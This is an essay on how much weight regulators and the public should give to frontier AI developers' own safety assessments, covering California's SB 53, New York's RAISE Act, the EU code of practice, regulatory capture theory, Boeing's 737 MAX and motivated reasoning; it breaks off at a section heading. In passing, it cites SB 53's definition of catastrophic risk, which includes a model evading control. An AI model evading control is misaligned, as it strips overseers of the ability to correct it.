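# How much weight to give regulated firms' judgements of their own safety, and AI developers' in particular

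## What a safety self-assessment is and why regulators rely on it

A safety self-assessment is a firm's own judgement of the hazards it creates and whether its safeguards are adequate. Regulators in many industries rely on these judgements. Under the international Basel rules, supervisors let large banks use their own models to estimate the losses that determine how much capital the banks must hold. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates parts of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. Under many pollution laws, plants calculate their own emissions and report the totals.

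Companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models now assess the safety of their own products too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and whether their precautions are sufficient. California, New York and the European Union have written rules that rely on these judgements. The firms have the best information but also a large financial stake in the answer, so legislators, insurers and the public need a way to decide how far to believe them.

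### Measurement, inference and adequacy

The statement "the model is safe to release" combines three claims, each depending on the one before. The first is a measurement, such as a test score. The second is an inference about what that measurement implies for harm in the world. The third is the adequacy judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model that is good at finding security holes. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into 9 of 40 simulated company networks. The developer adds a filter that refuses requests for help with attacks, and it stops 97% of harmful requests in a test. From these results, the safety team concludes that releasing the model would add about a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars. Management finds that risk acceptable and releases the model.

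An outsider with the model, the test networks and a few weeks can check the measurements by repeating them. Nine out of 40 is 22.5%, and with so few tasks, luck alone could easily move a second score by ten percentage points. But if the second run scored 30 out of 40, the developer would have to explain the difference. The score also depends on the testers' choices, since a team that spends a day trying to get the best performance from the model will usually record a lower score than a team that spends a month. An outsider can still do the month of work and publish the result.

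The inference is harder to check. An attacker who tries once gets past a 97% filter 3% of the time. If the attacker rewords the request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. With fifty attempts it is about 78%. If the filter's failures cluster on a few topics, so that rewording hardly helps, the figure stays near 3%. The 97% measurement is compatible with all of these figures. To get from that measurement to one in a thousand, the team must also guess how many attackers want this kind of help and how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones. An outsider can redo the calculation with other guesses, but the developer holds the evidence that would favour one guess over another, such as logs of what users actually attempt.

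Suppose everyone accepts the estimate of one in a thousand. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, and release looks like an easy decision to a developer that expects to earn a few hundred million from the model. The people whose hospital or bank would go down do not share in that revenue, and they might accept a chance of no more than one in a hundred thousand. No experiment can settle this disagreement, and experience will not settle it soon. Even if the true chance were one in 20, there would be a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first year. It helps if the firm sets a limit in advance, because outsiders can then check whether the firm kept to it, though this leaves open whether the limit was right.

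The information AI developers publish leaves gaps at each of these levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. It adds that readers usually cannot tell whether the conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

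### Why regulators rely on the firm

The simplest reason regulators rely on self-assessments is that the firm has the data, staff and machines. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article critical of the arrangement, says that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She says most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

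Outsiders also often need a developer's agreement to measure its models. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway points out. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from the labs it works with. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share internal information with outsiders, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

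Outside assessment is also expensive. In the hypothetical case, the outsider needs forty working network simulations and specialists who can run them, and needs both again for the next model a few months later. Some of the relevant facts should also stay confidential, because a full public account of how the filter fails would show people how to get past it.

There is a respectable argument for relying on the firm, at least for a while. Gallagher attacks the results of doing so in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of corporate AI policies. But she grants that the companies had the deepest technical understanding of their systems and that conventional regulation could not keep pace. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to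 define the best standards, so a law that prescribes little may be better.

Drug companies run the clinical trials of their own medicines and analyse the results. The Food and Drug Administration sets the framework for the trials and judges whether the results are adequate for the drug to go on sale. Hatheway is therefore only half right to offer medicines as an industry where society does not leave companies to evaluate their own risks. A firm's superior knowledge is a strong reason to let it measure risk, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear. That decision depends on values and on who would bear the harm, and running the tests gives the firm no special insight into either.

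### How AI developers assess themselves

One kind of self-assessment document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google and xAI publish similar policies. Gallagher observes that the four differ in rigour but share a structure of tiered thresholds that trigger specific precautions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. A template framework from METR (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, lists the usual steps in order: identify the risks, analyse them, determine whether they are acceptable, and specify the mitigations.

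When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the tests and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, which argue that the risk from their models is at a stated level. Executives summarise the same judgements when they testify to legislatures. A system card consists largely of measurements, a risk report is mostly inference, and testimony often includes only the conclusion.

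One common shortcut makes the middle step hard to see. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes current practice as typically comparing test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk. In the invented case, the developer might have a rule that any model that breaks into fewer than 20 of the 40 networks can be released. Nobody then has to write down the one-in-a-thousand figure, but whoever chose 20 still made the inference, and a reader who sees only the rule cannot tell how.

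### What the law leaves to the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers": companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. Under the operative section, available as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches:

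- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.

The section sets no threshold of its own and no maximum level of risk, and no official has to approve a release. With each new model, the developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of its models, every three months by default. The public does not see the summaries sent to the office.

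The definitions also leave room for judgement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition gives no number for "material", so the developer first decides whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar attack qualifies. The developer also first decides whether an event is a "critical safety incident" that it must report within 15 days.

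SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes the risk is low, because that belief suits the company, is speaking in good faith, so the state would have to show that the statement was unreasonable. That may be feasible for a test score, but there is little agreed standard for what counts as a reasonable judgement of adequacy. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's method a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, which seems a fair description.

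New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature replaced the original text in 2026, and the new version closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The wording in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is slightly more demanding. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, but the developer still defines the thresholds and reviews whether its own mitigations are adequate. The good-faith exception is the same as California's.

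New York has somewhat more oversight. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act. Large developers must register with the office, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty gives developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise little in them, since a vague framework is hard to breach. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently and help the office review the frameworks, so an outsider with some expertise will at least read them.

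The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. Providers may sign the code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025, which sets out one way to comply, or show compliance by other means. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, gaining access to models and recalling them, start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

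The code is the most explicit of the three about who judges. Under Commitment 4, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories set their own criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether the model's risk is acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. Some provisions narrow the developer's choice. Companies must define measurable risk tiers beforehand, which AI Frontiers counts as a gain over deciding at release. The safety chapter from the European Commission (2025) also has signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, though the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for companies that cannot find a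 qualified evaluator.

So in all three places the developer measures, infers and judges adequacy first. The EU differs mainly in that the Commission can afterwards gain access to the model itself. California may go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills based on them from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The auditor laws that Newsom signed in September do not require any developer to get an audit, but Illinois will require one from the start of 2027.

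### Conflict of interest, bias and noise

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgement but gain from one particular answer. The term describes their position and implies nothing about how they behave in it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described such a position unusually frankly in remarks that Gallagher quotes. He said the policy's earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a costly slowdown. He added that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, which is consistent with the conflict of interest he described and is itself a self-assessment.

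If the pressure did distort a firm's estimates, the distortion would be a bias, not noise. Noise is error that falls on either side of the truth and cancels out over many estimates, while bias is error that leans one way and remains after averaging. Suppose five models each have a true risk of 10 on some scale. Firm A estimates 4, 16, 9, 13 and 8, which average 10. Firm B estimates 6, 7, 6, 5 and 6, which average 6. Mean squared error, the usual measure of overall inaccuracy, equals the square of the bias plus the variance, and by that measure the two firms do about equally badly (17.2 for A, 16.4 for B).

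B looks like the more careful firm to a reader who does not know the true value, because its numbers agree with one another. More reports from A would bring the average closer to the true value, but more reports from B would only make its wrong answer look more certain. Comparing developers does not help if they are all biased in the same direction. Bias can also arise innocently, since a set of tests that misses a whole class of attack will lower every estimate, whatever the tester stands to gain.

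A first-party assessment is one a firm makes of itself, and a third-party assessment is one made by an outside body. Brundage and colleagues want third-party assessment for frontier AI, with deep access to non-public information, and think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". But they also grade third-party assessments by how much confidence they can support, and at the lower grades the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. Only at the highest grade could an auditor rule out material deception, and that grade is not yet feasible. An outside report today therefore still rests in part on the firm's own word, so hiring an outsider still leaves the question of how much that word should count when the firm knows most and has most to gain.

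## Regulatory capture and the firm's own judgement

A firm's biased self-assessment would matter less if a regulator reliably corrected it. Research on regulatory capture examines why a regulator might fail to. Regulation is captured when the regulated industry's own actions turn it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Capture affects the regulator rather than the firm's judgement, so it can occur without bias, and bias can occur without it. A chemical company could estimate its risk of an explosion accurately and still persuade friendly officials to waive the rule that would make it fix the plant. Another company could sincerely underrate the same risk, and an inspector could redo the calculation and correct it.

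### How industries come to influence their regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought firms usually prefer control over entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since it was created in 1938. Each voter loses too little from such a policy to bother learning about it, while the industry gains enough to organise.

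Stigler's evidence was a comparison of the weight limits that 48 American states put on four-wheel trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railway journeys were long, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long railway journeys also tend to be sparsely populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so officials serving the public might have set the same limits.

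Stigler's account gives the firm's judgement of its own hazards no role. Railways know what they want and get it through political strength. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made information central in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a firm knows its own costs, Congress does not, and an agency sometimes finds out. The agency can tell Congress or keep quiet, and the firm will reward silence if the truth would lead Congress to impose tougher terms. If Congress could see the costs for itself, the firm would have no reason to reward the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group that wants inefficient regulation has more power when the industry's information advantage over Congress is larger. In a working-paper version with the same title, they reject the idea that regulation simply goes to whichever group would pay most for it.

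The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a developer will earn $200 million from a model, and only the developer and one agency have seen logs that would stop the release. The agency's silence is worth up to $200 million to the developer, but it would be worth nothing if the logs were published. If the logs could only delay the release by a month, at a cost of $5 million, silence would be worth at most $5 million. Laffont and Tirole expect governments to respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake, as in this second case. They show in theory when capture can be profitable, but they do not estimate how often it happens.

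An industry can also capture its regulator without rewarding anyone. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how long or technical the comments can be. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how well-funded participants send letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions until groups with less money can no longer afford to read the file. She called this information capture, and argued that it works even on officials determined to resist it and even when the dominant firms have no plan to manipulate anyone. A regulator can also depend on the firm for facts it cannot check, which is the more obvious danger with AI.

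Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. They sorted the sources cited in each comment by type. For comments of the same length, businesses introduced less evidence than other commenters, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that information capture happens through comments alone. This is decent evidence that firms don't swamp agencies with information, at least through comments. It is weaker evidence on whether agencies depend on firms for information, because a developer that writes "our internal tests show the model is safe" cites no source but still gives the agency a claim it cannot check.

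Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook. Kwak (2014) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as part of their own group, meet socially or look up to. An official influenced in this way sincerely believes that helping the industry serves the public. Engstrom (2013) calls this a "creeping colonization of ideas", in contrast to the classic account, in which some interests win because they are easier to organise.

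One of Kwak's examples concerns self-assessment. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks use their own models to calculate their net capital, the cushion they hold against losses. This let them borrow more. In exchange, the commission gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it hardly used them.

Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to demonstrate. An official who believes in free markets might make the same decision whether the belief came from a university course or from years of lunches with bankers. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his paper was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded this problem, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are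 needed to explain them.

### What someone alleging capture has to show

Kwak's chapter appeared in a book that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited to raise the standard of evidence for claims of capture. The book defines capture as regulation moving "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's "intent and action". Someone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required and trace repeated departures from it, in the industry's favour, to something the industry did on purpose. Wagner's unintended version of information capture fails the last requirement, though it may harm the public just as much.

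Kwak doubts that even financial deregulation fully meets the standard. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, because a reasonable risk can turn out badly. Many of the contested decisions had respectable arguments for them at the time, such as the claim that freer markets would make credit cheaper. He finds particular acts harder to defend, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

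Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify the regulation. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if it pushes the net benefit below η, so that B − K − C is less than η, and weak if the regulation is still worth having.

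Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million. If officials accept the firms' optimistic assumptions and the rule loses $25 million of its benefit, the public is still $35 million better off than with no rule. Assuming any positive net benefit justifies the rule, abolishing it would make sense only if the loss exceeded $60 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is rare.

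A safety approval can lead the users of a product to drop some of their own precautions. If a hospital does this and the official who approved the product only repeated the manufacturer's view, the hospital may be less safe than it would have been without the approval.

### From the firm's interest to a weaker check

Capture and bias could reinforce each other through a chain of four steps:

1. The firm's interest shapes its self-assessment.
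2. The regulator adopts the assessment.
3. Checks on the firm weaken.
4. Weaker checks leave the firm more room to lean in its next assessment.

The theories of capture offer little evidence that a firm's interests distort its own judgement. They take the industry's interests as given and explain how it gets the regulation it wants. The evidence on distortion comes mostly from psychology and from studies of professionals such as auditors and doctors.

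They are much better at explaining why a regulator would adopt the firm's assessment. Laffont and Tirole explain why an agency might hide what it knows, and Wagner and Kwak explain why it might never find out or never doubt the firm's view. Adopting the firm's assessment can also be reasonable. In work that Moss and Carpenter summarise, the political scientist Nolan McCarty shows that a regulator pursuing the public interest in a complex field may still seem to favour industry, because it needs industry's information. The public may do better under that arrangement than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

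Relying on firms' own risk reports can weaken checks even without capture. Agencies send inspectors where they think the danger is. If an agency inspects plants in proportion to their reported risk, a plant that reports a risk of 5 when its true risk is 10 receives half the inspections it should. The understatement reduces the scrutiny that would have exposed it. Political pressure can weaken checks further. Moss and Carpenter think that industry efforts to shrink regulation, which they call corrosive capture, are now probably much more common than industry efforts to expand it.

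The last step, that firms' self-assessments drift further from the truth as checks weaken, is closer to conjecture. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of catching a flattering assumption, and being caught costs the firm $10 million. The expected cost is $5 million, so a firm that would save $3 million by making the assumption does better not to. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected cost is $1 million and the assumption becomes profitable. A sincere firm makes no such calculation, but it too hears about fewer of its mistakes when checks are weak. The argument is reasonable, but none of Stigler, Laffont and Tirole, Wagner or Kwak sets out to measure whether this drift occurs. Courts, journalists and rival interest groups can also interrupt the process, and Moss and Carpenter credit such defences with preventing the worst capture.

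### Boeing's 737 MAX

Official inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX documented something close to this sequence. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing employees made many of the 737 MAX certification findings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had described MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as modifying an existing system and acting only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not review it in detail.

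Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and simultaneous warnings that a real crew would face. Boeing inferred from their reactions that a real crew would respond as quickly, which the test could not show.

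Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. According to the final report of the House transportation committee's majority staff, published in September 2020, in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting show concern that calling MCAS a new function could bring more certification and training work. Boeing also had a financial stake in whether pilots would need simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots did.

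During flight testing in 2016, Boeing made MCAS able to move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and extended it to lower speeds. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA agreed that pilots of the older 737 needed no simulator training for the new one, and that the manual could leave MCAS out. After the first crash, the agency's own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

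The FAA's decisions about MCAS seem to reflect dependence on Boeing's information more than a willingness to take Boeing's side. Officials decided what training pilots would need without knowing what the software could do. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged. Other findings are closer to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The House investigators described FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists on other safety questions, to Boeing's benefit. A panel of international aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

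Boeing's case supports the middle of the chain well. A low hazard rating meant that MCAS got little attention, so the more powerful version was accepted because of the weaker one's reputation. The case also gives some support to the last step, but it involves only one aircraft, which investigators chose because it crashed. The FAA delegated findings in the same way on airliners that have flown safely for decades.

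### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how AI companies influence policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often named these channels:

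| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and measures policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, meetings, hearings and court filings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Sharing information selectively, withholding it or giving false information |
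| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to people of higher standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |

Information management is the channel closest to self-assessment, and experts mentioned it in about half the interviews. But the interviewer showed them a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list. The counts also measure how many experts recognised a channel, not how much policy it changed.

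Wei and colleagues report that most of the experts they interviewed did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They also named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts agreed so little on the other goals that it is hard to say what the public interest required, and therefore hard to show that policy departed from it. The interviews also predate California's and New York's frontier AI laws, so they provide no evidence on how regulators handle the self-assessments those laws require.

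In June 2026, a larger study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and revolving doors to "ethics washing". The team looked for these in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. Two team members labelled each article separately, then settled differences by discussion. The team recorded 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and cases of companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

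The method can show that journalists report many kinds of industry influence, but the totals are unreliable. Before discussion, the two labellers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters stories, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on who picked the articles. The list also covers more than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since a company that ignores copyright law may do great harm without influencing any regulator.

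Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than their data. The two studies make it reasonable to believe that AI companies try to influence policy through many channels. Neither documents a regulator adopting a developer's mistaken self-assessment, as the FAA did with Boeing's.

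### Three hard cases

Firms sometimes lobby for stricter rules. On Stigler's theory, they do so because the rules will hurt their rivals more. If every new model needs $20 million of safety testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a similar point about drug approval and about American banking reform after the financial crisis, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large firms bear the costs of such rules much more easily than small ones, even where the rules make people safer on balance.

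A rule can protect both the public and incumbent firms, so a firm's support for it doesn't show whether it does either. The rule's details are better evidence. California's law exempts small developers from its main duties, so it would be a poor way to keep them out of the market. A large developer would gain more from a rule that is expensive to comply with but lets each firm judge its own safeguards, because the expense would deter competitors and the developer would keep its discretion. Whether a firm's warnings about danger also serve its interests is a related question, but it affects the firm's credibility rather than the regulator's independence.

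A regulator may also agree with industry because industry is right. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, which suited existing stations, and scholars long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and the makers of radio sets.

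An outsider cannot tell from approval rates whether a regulator agrees with firms because their assessments are sound or because it approves everything. Suppose firms submit 100 safety assessments and 95 are sound. A perfect regulator would approve 95, and one that approves everything would approve 100. The two differ on only five filings, and an outsider usually does not know which five. The outsider can instead look at whether the regulator collected its own data, what it asked the firm to redo, and what it has refused.

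The third difficulty is that AI has had hardly any regulator to capture, since even California's law includes no approval step. Industry could still capture the legislature, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed counted an absence of rules among the possible results of capture. But legislators also fail to act because they disagree or are slow, and Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if industry influence produced it.

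A firm's judgement of its own safety can be biased even when there is no regulator to capture. If nobody else has to approve a release, there is one fewer chance to catch a mistake in the developer's judgement. Outside testers and auditors may do some of a regulator's work, but Wei and colleagues list influence over such private bodies as a separate channel of capture. Capture theory was developed for government agencies and is of limited help in a field where firms do most of the judging themselves.

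### Is capture alleged too easily?

Moss and Carpenter think past claims of capture have often been greatly exaggerated. Almost any regulatory decision favours someone, so the fact that a group benefited does not show that it arranged the decision. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, is a standard example of a captured agency. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that industry did influence the agency, but that some of its friendliness to oil companies came from voters and from legislators who had given it conflicting goals.

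Accusations of capture are also politically useful. Wallach, reviewing Carpenter and Moss's book, describes the authority of social science being turned into "rhetorical weaponry". In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for relying on general law rather than AI-specific statutes, partly because big technology companies would shape any such statute in their own favour. Birhane and colleagues use the fear of capture to call for stronger regulation. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that allege capture are sincere. Because the accusation can support both more law and less, anyone making it needs good evidence about the particular regulator.

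The objection is right about the diagnosis, and a high standard of proof is appropriate before anyone abolishes an agency or accuses its staff. But a lack of proof is weak evidence that an agency is independent when the influence works through private meetings, shared assumptions and data that only the firm holds. Someone deciding how far to trust an approved safety claim also doesn't need to prove capture, and can ask instead what the agency checked. If the agency would have approved the filing whether or not the claim was true, its approval adds nothing to the firm's own word, even if every official was honest.

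## Motivated reasoning among auditors, doctors and expert witnesses

Theories of capture leave open whether a firm's interests distort what people inside it believe. Psychologists have studied that question, including among professionals whose job is to be impartial. In what they call motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a conclusion affects which evidence they seek, believe or question. For example, an auditor who wants to keep a client can sincerely come to think that the client's accounts are sound.

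### How a wish becomes a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal use the facts and rules of thumb they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the answer they want.

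One of Kunda's examples is people who want to believe that they will do well in their studies. They search their memories and recall more successes than failures. They may also build a theory, for instance that stubborn people do well in exams and that they have always been stubborn. If the resulting case would persuade a neutral observer, they accept the conclusion. Kunda describes such people as maintaining an "illusion of objectivity", since they don't notice that they searched only part of their memories, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally persuasive case for the opposite view.

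The need to make a respectable case for a conclusion also limits motivated reasoning. In Kunda's account, people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the evidence is strong. For example, a student who has failed every exam for three years will find it hard to argue that they will succeed, however much they want to.

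In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed that people check unwelcome evidence more thoroughly than welcome evidence. In one experiment, described on the blog Decision Science News, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly damning information about him, and could stop as soon as they felt sure. Participants who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In another, participants believed they were testing their saliva for an enzyme deficiency, but the test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Those who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news watched it for longer, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant good news.

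Asking for more evidence is usually a good habit, but it does harm if only bad news prompts it. Suppose a model is dangerous, and a test detects the danger 80% of the time. A team that runs the test once has a 20% chance of missing it. A second team accepts any clean result as final, but after an alarm it looks for faults in the test and runs it again, up to three times in all. If the runs are independent, that team has a 49% chance of missing the danger (1 − 0.8³). Each rerun may have had a good reason, such as a bug in the test, but someone who reads only the final result sees that the model passed and doesn't learn of any earlier alarms.

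Kunda reviewed experiments that gave participants a reason to be accurate by telling them they would have to justify their judgements to others. Participants reasoned more carefully, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Being told afterwards made no difference, apparently because they had already taken the evidence in carelessly. These participants had no preferred answer, so the experiments don't show how well accountability works when people want a particular conclusion. The experiments do suggest that a developer's staff would gain more from knowing about an outside review before testing starts than from hearing about it once the results are in.

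### Why ambiguous questions are the most vulnerable

If people believe only what they can justify, the room for bias depends on how many answers they could justify. A risk estimate usually leaves a lot of room because it combines several quantities that nobody knows well, whereas a test score of 9 out of 40 leaves very little.

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying the number of people who would attempt an attack, the share of them who would get past the safeguards, and the share of those who would succeed because of the model's help. For each quantity, informed people could defend values that span a factor of three. An analyst who always takes the lowest defensible value will get a risk 27 times smaller than one who always takes the highest. If the highest values give a risk of one in 1,000, the lowest give one in 27,000, and a reviewer checking the smaller estimate line by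 line would find no unreasonable number.

Psychologists have seen the same dependence on ambiguity in expert witnesses, whose lean towards the side that hired them is called adversarial allegiance. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes earlier work by McAuliff and Arter, which found this lean among experts in cases of suspected child sexual abuse, particularly where the evidence was too thin to point clearly to one conclusion.

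### Auditors and agents

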